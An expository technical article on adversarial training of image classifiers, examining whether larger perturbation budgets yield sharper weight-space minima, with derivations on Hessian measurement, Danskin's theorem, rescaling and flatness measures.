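# Sharpness of minima in adversarially robust training

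## What are adversarial training, sharp minima and robust generalisation?

Adversarial training makes neural networks more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Networks trained without it fail badly on such inputs. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the network labelled 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly. It got essentially none right under an attack that could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely see. With adversarial training, the same architecture labelled 79.4% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 43.7% under attack.

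At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm searches for altered versions of the current training images that raise the loss, a number that is high when the network puts little probability on the correct class. The weights are then adjusted to lower the loss on those versions. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape over the weights, with training as a descent into a valley. A sharp minimum is a narrow valley, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a great deal, and a flat minimum is a broad one. The claim that stronger attacks during training lead to sharper minima has been in the literature since 2020. Many researchers also suspect that sharp minima go with poor performance on unseen data, an older and more contested idea.

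### Training against the worst input

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Written for a finite training set, it is

$$\min_{w} L_\varepsilon(w), \qquad L_\varepsilon(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,w).$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, *x*ᵢ for a training input with label *y*ᵢ, δᵢ for the attacker's change to that input, and ℓ for the loss on one example. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is the training. The adversarial budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to each input. At ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing and the problem reduces to ordinary training, which is why *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial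 Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) treats ordinary training as the zero end of a scale of budgets. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so for any fixed weights it can only raise the robust loss or leave it unchanged, but this does not imply that the loss also curves more steeply.

The meaning of a budget ε depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each coordinate. The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, for colour values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. Each value can then move by up to 8 of the original levels, about 3% of its range. (Some papers keep the raw scale and write ε = 8 for the same budget.) Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a common value is 128/255, or about 0.5. The two budgets are hard to compare by their numbers alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072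 values, so an attack that moves all of them by 8/255 has Euclidean length 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255. But within that ℓ2 budget, an attacker can move one value by half its range, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ budget repeats the step

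$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(x^{(t)},y;w\big)\Big).$$

Each step computes how the loss responds to each colour value and moves every value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection then clips any value that is now more than ε from its original. For example, if a value starts at 100 on the raw scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the step normally follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a set length, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε.

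Mądry and colleagues trained a widened ResNet on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps of size 2 at ε = 8, starting each time from a random point within the budget. The network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Reported robustness is therefore specific to the attack used, and PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss by an uncertain amount but cannot overestimate it. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly. Gradient-based search is therefore probably not missing much, though rare inputs with much higher loss could still exist.

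After the attack produces the altered images, the weight update uses the gradient of the loss at those images, as it would for ordinary data. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this gradient gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem's conditions fail for real networks because their activation functions have kinks and the attacks are approximate. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the training loss still kept falling.

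### Robust loss and robust overfitting

The clean loss is the average loss on unaltered inputs. The robust loss is *L*_ε above, the average of the worst loss within the budget around each input. Robust error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong under attack. The robust generalisation gap is the robust loss or error on test data minus its value on the training data, at the same budget.

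In ordinary deep learning, practitioners commonly train for as long as they can, because test performance tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that in adversarial training, the robust test loss starts to rise after a certain point while the robust training loss keeps falling. The paper calls this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, it rose less, from 28.4% to 31.1%. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping early prevented most of this degradation. Plain PGD training stopped at its best point matched TRADES, a more elaborate method that had looked like a substantial advance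 (43.2% against a reported 43.4%).

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust loss deteriorating much more than robust error. The overfitted network's robust test loss rose to around 4, which is worse than the loss of ln 10, about 2.3, from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Most of the increase came from images the network already misclassified, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly. It therefore matters whether a study relates sharpness to robust loss or to robust error, and whether it examines the best checkpoint or the last one.

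### Curvature in the weights

Shift the weights of a trained network by a small vector *v*. To second order, the loss becomes

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+\nabla L(w)^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}H\,v,$$

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use this expansion at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the middle term drops out. If *v* has length *s* and points along an eigenvector of *H* with eigenvalue λ, the remaining term equals ½λ*s*². The largest eigenvalue thus fixes the steepest rise available for a shift of given length, and that eigenvalue is the sharpness of the solution.

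A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05 where the curvature is 10, and by 0.5 where the curvature is 100. The second increase is more than a fifth of the difference in loss between perfect prediction and assigning equal probability to each of ten classes.

The largest eigenvalue describes only one direction among millions, and the loss may be nearly flat along most of the others. The weights may also not be at an exact minimum when training stops. If the gradient there still has length 1, a shift of 0.1 can add up to 0.1 to the loss through the gradient term alone, twice what a curvature of 10 would add. The largest eigenvalue also depends on how the weights are scaled, so comparing two networks by their raw sharpness requires care.

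### Weight space and input space

Adversarial training could make a network less sensitive to attacks and still lead to sharper minima. The loss ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*) depends on both the input and the weights, and one can measure its curvature in either. Sharpness refers to curvature in the weights, which stay fixed when an attack changes the input.

The evidence that adversarial training flattens the loss concerns the loss as a function of the input, not the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. They computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian over the 3,072 input values at 100 random test images, and found that the extra training made them much smaller. They also showed why this should help. If the loss near an image is roughly quadratic,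 higher curvature brings the nearest misclassified point closer, given the same loss value and slope at the image. When they penalised input curvature directly, without adversarial examples, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Adversarial training reached 43.7%, but 36.3% is far enough above zero to suggest that input flatness accounts for much of the robustness.

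None of this constrains the weights. In a model with one weight and the loss ½(*wx* − *y*)², the second derivative is *w*² in the input and *x*² in the weight. Cutting the weight from 2 to 1 lowers the curvature in the input from 4 to 1 and leaves the curvature in the weight unchanged. An attack that pushes the input from 1 to 1.5 raises the curvature in the weight from 1 to 2.25 and leaves the curvature in the input unchanged. Real networks tie the two together in more complicated ways, but the min-max objective still penalises only one of these sensitivities directly. It penalises a loss that rises when inputs move within the budget but has no term for a loss that rises when weights move, so a network can become flatter in its inputs while becoming sharper in its weights.

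### Why flatness might matter

The idea that flat minima generalise well goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights inside such a region need little numerical precision, so the network can be described briefly, and by the minimum description length principle simpler descriptions should overfit less. Another argument is that the loss surface on test data resembles the one on training data but does not coincide with it. If the two differ by a shift of 0.1 in the weights, the shift raises the test loss at the training minimum by 0.05 in a valley of curvature 10 and by 0.5 in a valley of curvature 100. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) supplied the best-known early evidence, from ordinary, non-adversarial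 training. It compared six networks trained with small and with large batches. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, large batches lowered test accuracy from 89.2% to 87.3%, while sharpness, measured as the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the weights, rose from about 9% to about 925%.

The link between flat minima and good generalisation is disputed. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights of common networks can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used measures that such rescaling does not affect and still found little correlation between sharpness and test error in modern settings. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set. *Flat Minima and Generalization*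 (2025) constructed cases in a simplified convex setting where flat minima fail on new data and sharp ones generalise perfectly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that standard regularisation often produces sharper minima, sometimes together with better generalisation and robustness. Even without adversarial attacks, then, a sharp minimum does not necessarily generalise poorly.

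The central claim about adversarial training comes from Liu and colleagues, who concluded from Hessian measurements that minima are sharper when the adversarial budget is larger. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) complicates that claim. In its experiments with gradient descent at a constant step size η, sharpness rose at first and then drifted down, with oscillations, to well below 2/η, the level around which it hovers in ordinary training. Do larger budgets lead to sharper solutions in general, or only under some training procedures and measurements? What in the worst-case loss would make it curve more steeply in the weights? Does sharpness predict how well robustness carries over to unseen data, and does deliberately flattening the solution make the network harder to attack?

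## How is sharpness measured when the inputs are adversarial?

The Hessian of a neural network is too large to store, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues indirectly. In adversarial training, the worst-case inputs also change when the weights do. A second derivative can account for this change, but researchers usually ignore it, which limits what they can learn about the perturbation budget from these measurements.

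### Curvature without the matrix

Even the smallest network in Feng and Paudice's experiments has 293,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 86 billion entries. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, present software that extracts information about the eigenvalues without ever forming the matrix. The algorithms only need the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector *v*, and one such product costs about as much as one gradient computation:

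$$\nabla_w\big(\nabla L(w)^{\top}v\big)=Hv.$$

Backpropagation gives the gradient, and the gradient's dot product with *v* is a single number. Differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives *Hv*, because *v* does not depend on the weights.

For example, a model with two weights *a* and *b*, output *ab* and target 1 has loss ½(*ab* − 1)² and gradient ((*ab* − 1)*b*, (*ab* − 1)*a*). The dot product of the gradient with *v* = (1, 0) is (*ab* − 1)*b*, whose derivatives are *b*² with respect to *a* and 2*ab* − 1 with respect to *b*. At *a* = *b* = 1, these derivatives give *Hv* = (1, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian. All four entries of the Hessian equal 1 at this point.

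Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeating this product. It multiplies a random vector by *H*, rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies again. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. In the two-weight model, (1, 0) becomes (1, 1)/√2 after one step, and the next product has length 2, which is the top eigenvalue. The method converges in one step here because the other eigenvalue is zero. With more weights, the second component halves relative to the first at every step if the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, but takes about 70 steps to halve if they are 10 and 9.9.

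To find further eigenvalues, the algorithm removes the directions it has already found and starts again. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) computed the top 20 eigenvalues this way, continuing until the relative error of each fell to 0.0001. Liu and colleagues used the same method for the top 20 eigenvalues of adversarially trained networks. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which could be negative, but this seems to be a minor problem. *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele) lists the largest and most negative eigenvalues for nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the most negative was at most about a quarter the size of the largest.

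The Lanczos algorithm combines the products that power iteration uses once and discards. After *q* products it has built a small *q* × *q* matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of *H*, usually with fewer products than power iteration needs. It must store several vectors as long as the weights, and rounding errors can produce spurious copies of an eigenvalue unless they are handled carefully. LOBPCG, a related method, improves a block of candidate eigenvectors together. At each step it picks the best combination of the current candidates, their errors and the previous step. Feng and Paudice used LOBPCG to follow sharpness during training. They recomputed the leading eigenvector every 100 training steps, and in between they reported *v*ᵀ*Hv* for the old eigenvector *v*. For a vector of length 1 this quantity cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, so the intermediate values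 are too low whenever the leading eigenvector has changed direction.

Lanczos steps can also estimate the whole spectrum. The *PyHessian* routine starts from a random vector, runs *q* steps and treats the eigenvalues of the resulting small matrix as a weighted sample of those of *H*. It then replaces each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve and averages over several random starts, each of which requires *q* products of *H* with a vector. The resulting curve shows roughly what share of directions is nearly flat, but it is a poor way to measure sharpness because a single eigenvalue out of 293,000 accounts for about 0.0003% of the area under it.

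The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, takes less computation to estimate. Hutchinson's method draws a vector *v* of random +1 and −1 entries, computes *v*ᵀ*Hv* and averages over many draws. Each draw requires one Hessian-vector product. In the two-weight model, *v*ᵀ*Hv* is 4 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, which averages to the trace of 2. But one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 give the same trace, and negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones.

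These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the architecture and the data used. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that removing batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, lowered the top eigenvalue of a 20-layer ResNet from about 150 to about 100. In a 32-layer ResNet, the same change raised the trace from about 2,000 to about 10,000. Using test images instead of training images can matter even more. For one CIFAR-10 network in their 2018 paper, Yao and colleagues report a top eigenvalue of 0.64 on the training data and 32.78 on the test data.

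### Which loss should one differentiate?

For an adversarially trained network there are several candidates. One can ignore the attack and use the clean loss, as Stutz and colleagues did for their eigenvalues. One can also attack the images first and then treat the altered images *x*ᵢ′ as ordinary data, which gives the fixed-example Hessian:

$$H_{\text{fixed}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_w^2\,\ell(x_i',y_i;w),\qquad x_i'\ \text{held constant}.$$

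The full Hessian is the second derivative of the robust loss *L*_ε itself, in which the worst-case images move as the weights vary.

Feng and Paudice use the fixed-example version. They call it standard practice, citing six earlier papers, and say that differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. Published notation does not always show which version was used. Liu and colleagues write their Hessian as that of the robust loss, yet Feng and Paudice count them among those who hold the images fixed. Typical code holds the images fixed by default, because the attack returns them as plain numbers, with no record of how they depended on the weights.

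For the gradient, Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change δ* is the worst one within the budget, then

$$\nabla_w\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;w)=\nabla_w\,\ell(x+\delta^{*},y;w),$$

with δ* held constant on the right. To see why, suppose that the weights move a small distance *t* and that the best attack shifts by a similar amount in response. If the attack was at a peak of the loss inside the budget, the loss is level there, so the shift gains only something of order *t*². A gain of that order disappears from the first derivative but adds to the second. The shortcut therefore gives the right gradient and can give the wrong Hessian.

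Both conditions on the attack matter. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which also extends the theorem to networks that are not smooth in the weights, describes a case in which an attack that misses the worst input yields a gradient of zero, so training stalls at a point where it should continue. Even when the attack is exact, a gradient step can raise the robust loss if two inputs tie for worst. Suppose two changes to an image are equally harmful, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights are (1, 2) for one and (1, −2) for the other. A small step of size *t* against the first gradient lowers that loss by 5*t* but raises the other by 3*t*, so the robust loss goes up. The guarantee of descent that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem is therefore safe only when there is no tie, an objection that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of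 Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts.

### Why the full Hessian is never smaller

A short argument shows which way the shortcut errs. Take the current weights *w*₀, find the exact worst-case images there, and let *F*(*w*) be the average loss on those images as the weights vary. At any other weights the attacker could still choose the same images, and may have something better, so *L*_ε(*w*) ≥ *F*(*w*). At *w*₀ the two are equal. The gap *L*_ε − *F* is therefore never negative and is zero at *w*₀, which makes *w*₀ a minimum of the gap. If both functions have second derivatives there, the gap has zero gradient, which is Danskin's result again, and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Hence

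$$v^{\top}H_{\text{full}}\,v\ \ge\ v^{\top}H_{\text{fixed}}\,v\quad\text{for every } v.$$

Substituting the top eigenvector of the fixed-example Hessian shows that the full sharpness is at least as large as the fixed-example sharpness. The full trace is also at least as large as the fixed-example trace.

If the attack is exact, the standard measurement is therefore at most the sharpness of the robust loss. The two Hessians are equal at a budget of zero, which is ordinary training. So if fixed-example sharpness is higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training, full sharpness must be higher too. If fixed-example sharpness is lower, full sharpness may still be higher or lower. Comparing fixed-example sharpness at two positive budgets doesn't establish which has the higher full sharpness. If PGD misses the worst input, *F* is below the robust loss even at *w*₀, and the standard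 measurement can exceed the full sharpness.

The size of the discrepancy depends on where the worst input lies. Suppose it is an isolated peak strictly inside the budget. Write *A* for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the input, which has only negative eigenvalues at a well-curved peak, and *B* for the mixed second derivatives, with one row per input value and one column per weight. As the weights move, the peak moves at the rate (−*A*)⁻¹*B*, and for that example

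$$H_{\text{full}}=H_{\text{fixed}}+B^{\top}(-A)^{-1}B.$$

The correction is large when the weights strongly affect the slope of the loss with respect to the input. It is also large when the peak is broad, because a slight change in slope then moves the peak a long way.

Holding the worst-case input change fixed can understate the curvature of the robust loss, as an example with one weight *w* and one input change δ shows. Suppose the loss is ℓ = *w*δ − ½*c*δ², with *c* = 1 and |δ| limited to a budget of 0.5. At *w* = 0.2, the worst change is δ = 0.2, which is within the budget. If δ is held fixed there, the loss is linear in *w* and its second derivative is 0. But the robust loss near that point is ½*w*², whose second derivative is 1. The correction term equals this difference of 1, because it accounts for how the worst δ changes with *w*. At *w* = 0.8, the loss would be highest at δ = 0.8,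 but the budget limits δ to 0.5. The robust loss near that point is 0.5*w* − 0.125, and both second derivatives are 0.

The correction disappears at *w* = 0.8 because the budget holds the attack in place. The same happens at a corner of an ℓ∞ box, where every colour value has moved as far as the budget allows. If the loss would keep rising beyond the box in each of those directions, a small enough change in the weights cannot reverse any of the slopes, so the altered image stays the same as long as no distant input is tied for worst. The robust loss and the fixed-example loss are then equal for all nearby weights, and so are all their derivatives. If only some values are at their limits, only the free ones enter *A* and *B*.

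Yao and colleagues (2018) prove that the loss of a network with ReLU activations (units that pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise) is convex in the input almost everywhere. A convex function cannot have an isolated peak in the interior of a box or of one of its faces. For such networks, an isolated worst input must therefore be at a corner, unless it falls exactly where a ReLU switches between zero and positive output. Networks with smooth activations, such as the ones Feng and Paudice trained with GELU (a rounded version of the ReLU), can have interior peaks. An ℓ2 budget is a ball and has no corners, so the worst input can move along its surface as the weights change, and the correction generally remains.

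The usual ℓ∞ attacks, such as PGD, use only the signs of the gradient. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the attack returns exactly the same image. Differentiating through the attack would therefore take more computation and still give the fixed-example Hessian. Any correction from a loss peak inside the perturbation ball would show up only as small jumps when one reran the attack at different weights.

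### Kinks

Neither Hessian captures a kink, a point where the slope of the robust loss changes abruptly because the worst input jumps. Liu and colleagues give an example with the loss log(1 + e^(θ*x*)), where θ is a single weight and the input is *x* = 1. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move the input anywhere between −0.2 and 2.2. The worst input is 2.2 when θ is positive and −0.2 when it is negative. The slope of the robust loss is therefore −0.1 just to the left of θ = 0 and 1.1 just to the right, so the minimum is at θ = 0.

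Curvature has little to do with how steep this minimum is. Moving θ from 0 to 0.1 raises the robust loss by 0.116, of which the slope accounts for 0.110 and the second derivative on that side, 1.21, for only 0.006. The full Hessian does not exist at θ = 0. The fixed-example Hessian does, but every allowed input gives the same loss there, so the second derivative can be anywhere from 0 to 1.21 depending on which input the attack returns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of Danskin's theorem that covers this case. For losses convex in the weights, it replaces the single gradient with the range of slopes between those of the tied inputs, here −0.1 to 1.1.

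A kink is in effect infinite curvature at one point. In the earlier example, ℓ = *w*δ − ½*c*δ², the second derivative of the robust loss near *w* = 0 is 1/*c*. As *c* shrinks, this curvature grows but covers a narrower range of weights. At *c* = 0 the range shrinks to a single point, and the robust loss becomes 0.5|*w*|, which has a kink there. Proofs about sharpness have to exclude such points. Feng and Paudice, for instance, assume that training in the two-weight adversarial model they analyse never lands exactly where more than one input is worst or where the second derivative jumps.

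One can detect a kink by rerunning the attack at two points a finite distance apart and comparing the gradients. In Liu and colleagues' example, the slope changes by about 6.6 per unit of weight between θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1, and by about 61 per unit between θ = −0.01 and θ = 0.01. The measured value therefore depends on the distance chosen.

### The rescaling objection

The loss ½(*ab* − 1)² also shows what is wrong with comparing raw eigenvalues between networks. Every pair of weights with *ab* = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

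$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and *a*² + *b*². At *a* = *b* = 1 the sharpness is 2. At *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 it is 100.01. Dinh and colleagues based their objection on the same freedom in ReLU networks, where one can multiply the weights into a layer by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing any output. The objection applies in full to adversarial training. If two networks give the same output for every input, they also give the same output for every attacked input, and their robust losses are equal at every budget.

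Stutz and colleagues halved or doubled the weights of all the convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The batch normalisation layers that follow cancel this change, so robust test error stayed at 62.8% in both cases. The largest eigenvalue of the clean-loss Hessian, however, went from 1,990 to 7,936 when they halved the weights and to 505 when they doubled them. Both changes are close to the expected factor of four, since halving the weights doubles the size of a given shift relative to them.

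In 2018 Yao and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that such rescaling does not happen when one trains the same architecture and changes only the training settings. This addresses deliberately constructed counterexamples, but training settings can also change the size of the weights. If a larger budget left the convolutional weights 30% smaller, the top eigenvalue would roughly double even if the function stayed the same. A comparison of sharpness across budgets should therefore also report the weight norms, or use a measure that does not depend on them.

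### Measuring flatness relative to the weights

One remedy is to shift each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight model, raising both weights by 10% gives the same loss, ½(1.21 − 1)² ≈ 0.022, at *a* = *b* = 1 and at *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1. By contrast, adding a fixed 0.1 to *b* raises the loss by 0.005 at the first solution and by 0.5 at the second.

Filter normalisation, which Hao Li and colleagues devised for plotting loss landscapes, applies the idea to convolutional networks. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer. For a random direction ν in weight space, the method rescales the part belonging to filter *i* of layer *l* to the length of that filter's own weights:

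$$\hat\nu^{(l,i)}=\frac{\nu^{(l,i)}}{\|\nu^{(l,i)}\|_2}\,\|w^{(l,i)}\|_2.$$

Plotting the loss along the rescaled direction gives a curve that one can compare between networks. But judging sharpness from a plot is still largely subjective, and the same network can look flat or sharp depending on the direction chosen. Stutz and colleagues plotted the robust loss of a network trained with adversarial weight perturbations, a method meant to flatten that loss. It looked flat in random directions and very sharp in directions chosen to raise the loss.

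They therefore defined two numerical measures. Both allow shifts ν whose length in each layer is at most a fraction ξ of the length of that layer's weights:

$$B_\xi(w)=\{\,w+\nu:\ \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\ \text{for every layer } l\,\}.$$

Average-case flatness is the mean rise in robust loss over random shifts in this set, and worst-case flatness is the largest rise:

$$\text{average-case}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_\varepsilon(w+\nu)\big]-L_\varepsilon(w),\qquad \text{worst-case}=\max_{w+\nu\in B_\xi(w)}L_\varepsilon(w+\nu)-L_\varepsilon(w).$$

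Despite the measures' names, a higher value means a sharper solution. *L*_ε is the robust loss on test images, with the attack rerun from scratch at the shifted weights. Unlike the Hessian computed on fixed adversarial examples, the measures therefore include the effect of adversarial examples changing with the weights, and of any points between the original and shifted weights where the loss is not smooth.

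For the average-case measure, Stutz and colleagues drew ten random weight shifts for each batch of 128 images, with ξ = 0.5, and ran 20 PGD steps against each shifted network. They used the first 1,000 test images. They computed the loss at the unshifted weights with a stronger attack, the worst of ten restarts, which makes the measured rise in loss slightly too small. For the worst-case measure, they used a much smaller ξ of 0.003 and searched for the harmful shift and the adversarial images together, over 20 steps with ten restarts. They ran this search separately for each batch, so the worst shift could differ between batches, and the average rise can exceed what any single shift would cause across all batches.

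For very small ξ, the average-case measure behaves like a Hessian trace, with each layer weighted by the size of its weights, and the worst-case measure combines the slope with the curvature in the steepest directions. At ξ = 0.5, a random shift may be half as long as the layer's weights, and a second-order approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance.

On the rescaled ResNet-18s, both measures barely moved while the eigenvalue changed sixteenfold:

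| Convolutional weights | Largest eigenvalue (clean loss) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7,936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| As trained | 1,990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

Stutz and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to randomness in the computation. However, a limit set for each layer as a whole does not protect against every rescaling of the weights. Multiplying the weights into a single neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged but alters the proportions within each layer, which the limit does not correct for.

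When ξ was too small, fluctuations during training hid the changes in flatness that accompany robust overfitting, and when it was too large, the worst-case loss became unreasonably high. Chance differences between training runs also limit the precision of the measurement. When Stutz and colleagues retrained the same baseline, its worst-case flatness was 5.1 instead of 6.49, so a gap of that size between two single networks can arise even if they were trained the same way.

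## Do larger adversarial budgets give sharper solutions in trained networks?

Measurements from 2019 to 2021 mostly found that adversarial training gives sharper solutions than ordinary training, where the budget is zero, and that larger positive budgets give sharper solutions than smaller ones. However, only one of these studies computed Hessian eigenvalues for deep networks at several budgets. A 2018 study found that adversarial training made solutions flatter, probably because the study differentiated the clean loss.

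### Eigenvalues at rising budgets

In 2020 Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, at half its standard width, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For each network they estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the robust loss at its training budget. The leading eigenvalues rose with the budget on both datasets. The paper plots the spectra but does not tabulate the values, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the effect.

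These eigenvalues describe the loss only very close to a solution, so Liu and colleagues also moved the weights a finite distance and attacked the images again. Robust error rose sharply along the top eigenvector but stayed the same along random directions.

The adversarially trained networks had not settled at a minimum. Over the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the gradient was close to zero in ordinary training and was larger at larger adversarial budgets. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as still bouncing around when training stopped. They call the endpoints minima, but the spectra they compare come from solutions where the loss still had a slope.

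### What the control for loss scale leaves open

Doubling a loss function doubles every eigenvalue of its Hessian, so a difference in scale between the robust losses could look like a difference in sharpness. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues averaged the robust loss over ten random settings of the weights and divided the eigenvalues by that average. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 2.3034, 2.3044, 2.3053 and 2.3071, in order of increasing budget. On MNIST they went from 2.3029 at a budget of zero to 2.3432 at 0.4. Dividing by these numbers changes the ratio between any two networks' eigenvalues by less than 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on MNIST, so the ordering of the networks by sharpness stayed the same.

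In this control, a network with random weights gives each of the ten classes nearly the same probability, so its loss is close to ln 10, about 2.3026, at almost any budget. The averages therefore contain hardly any information about the trained networks.

In particular, they do not account for the loss at the solution. Liu and colleagues also compared the training curves and judged the losses similar in magnitude, but noted that the loss covered a smaller range during training when the budget was large. If all runs start near 2.3, a smaller range means the loss ends higher.

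For example, if a two-class network gives the correct class a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, and its second derivative with respect to the network's score is *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is about 0.001 at a loss of 0.001, 0.24 at a loss of 0.5 (where *p* is about 0.61), and 0.23 at a loss of 1. If the score is linear in the weights, the factor multiplies the whole Hessian, so a network with a loss of 0.5 is about 240 times as sharp as one with a loss of 0.001, even if their scores depend on the weights in exactly the same way. The level of the loss therefore affects a sharpness comparison most when one of the two networks fits its training data almost perfectly, as networks often do after ordinary training.

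Networks trained with larger budgets can fit their attacked training images much less well. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and attacked the training images at the budget each network was trained with. The networks classified 99.0% of these images correctly at a budget of zero, 81.9% at 4/255, 63.8% at 8/255 and 47.6% at 16/255.

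The normalisation also doesn't correct for the size of the weights, which affects the eigenvalues even when the function stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly at larger budgets during the first 2,000 updates. The weight norms may therefore also have differed at the end of training, though early movement is only weak evidence of that.

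Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that they divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 150. Another schedule might order the budgets differently, because sharpness depends on the step size and, as Feng and Paudice found in 2026, can drift down during adversarial training. The choice of checkpoint could also matter. Stutz and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue rose as their network overfitted, so two networks can differ in sharpness just because one has overfitted more when they are measured.

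### Attacking again at shifted weights

To account for weight size, Yamada and colleagues plotted the robust loss *L*_ε(*w* + α*h*) against α for random, filter-normalised directions *h*, which requires a new attack at every value of α. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The curves became sharper as the budget grew, which supports Liu and colleagues' ordering with a measure that accounts for the scale of each filter and changes in the adversarial images.

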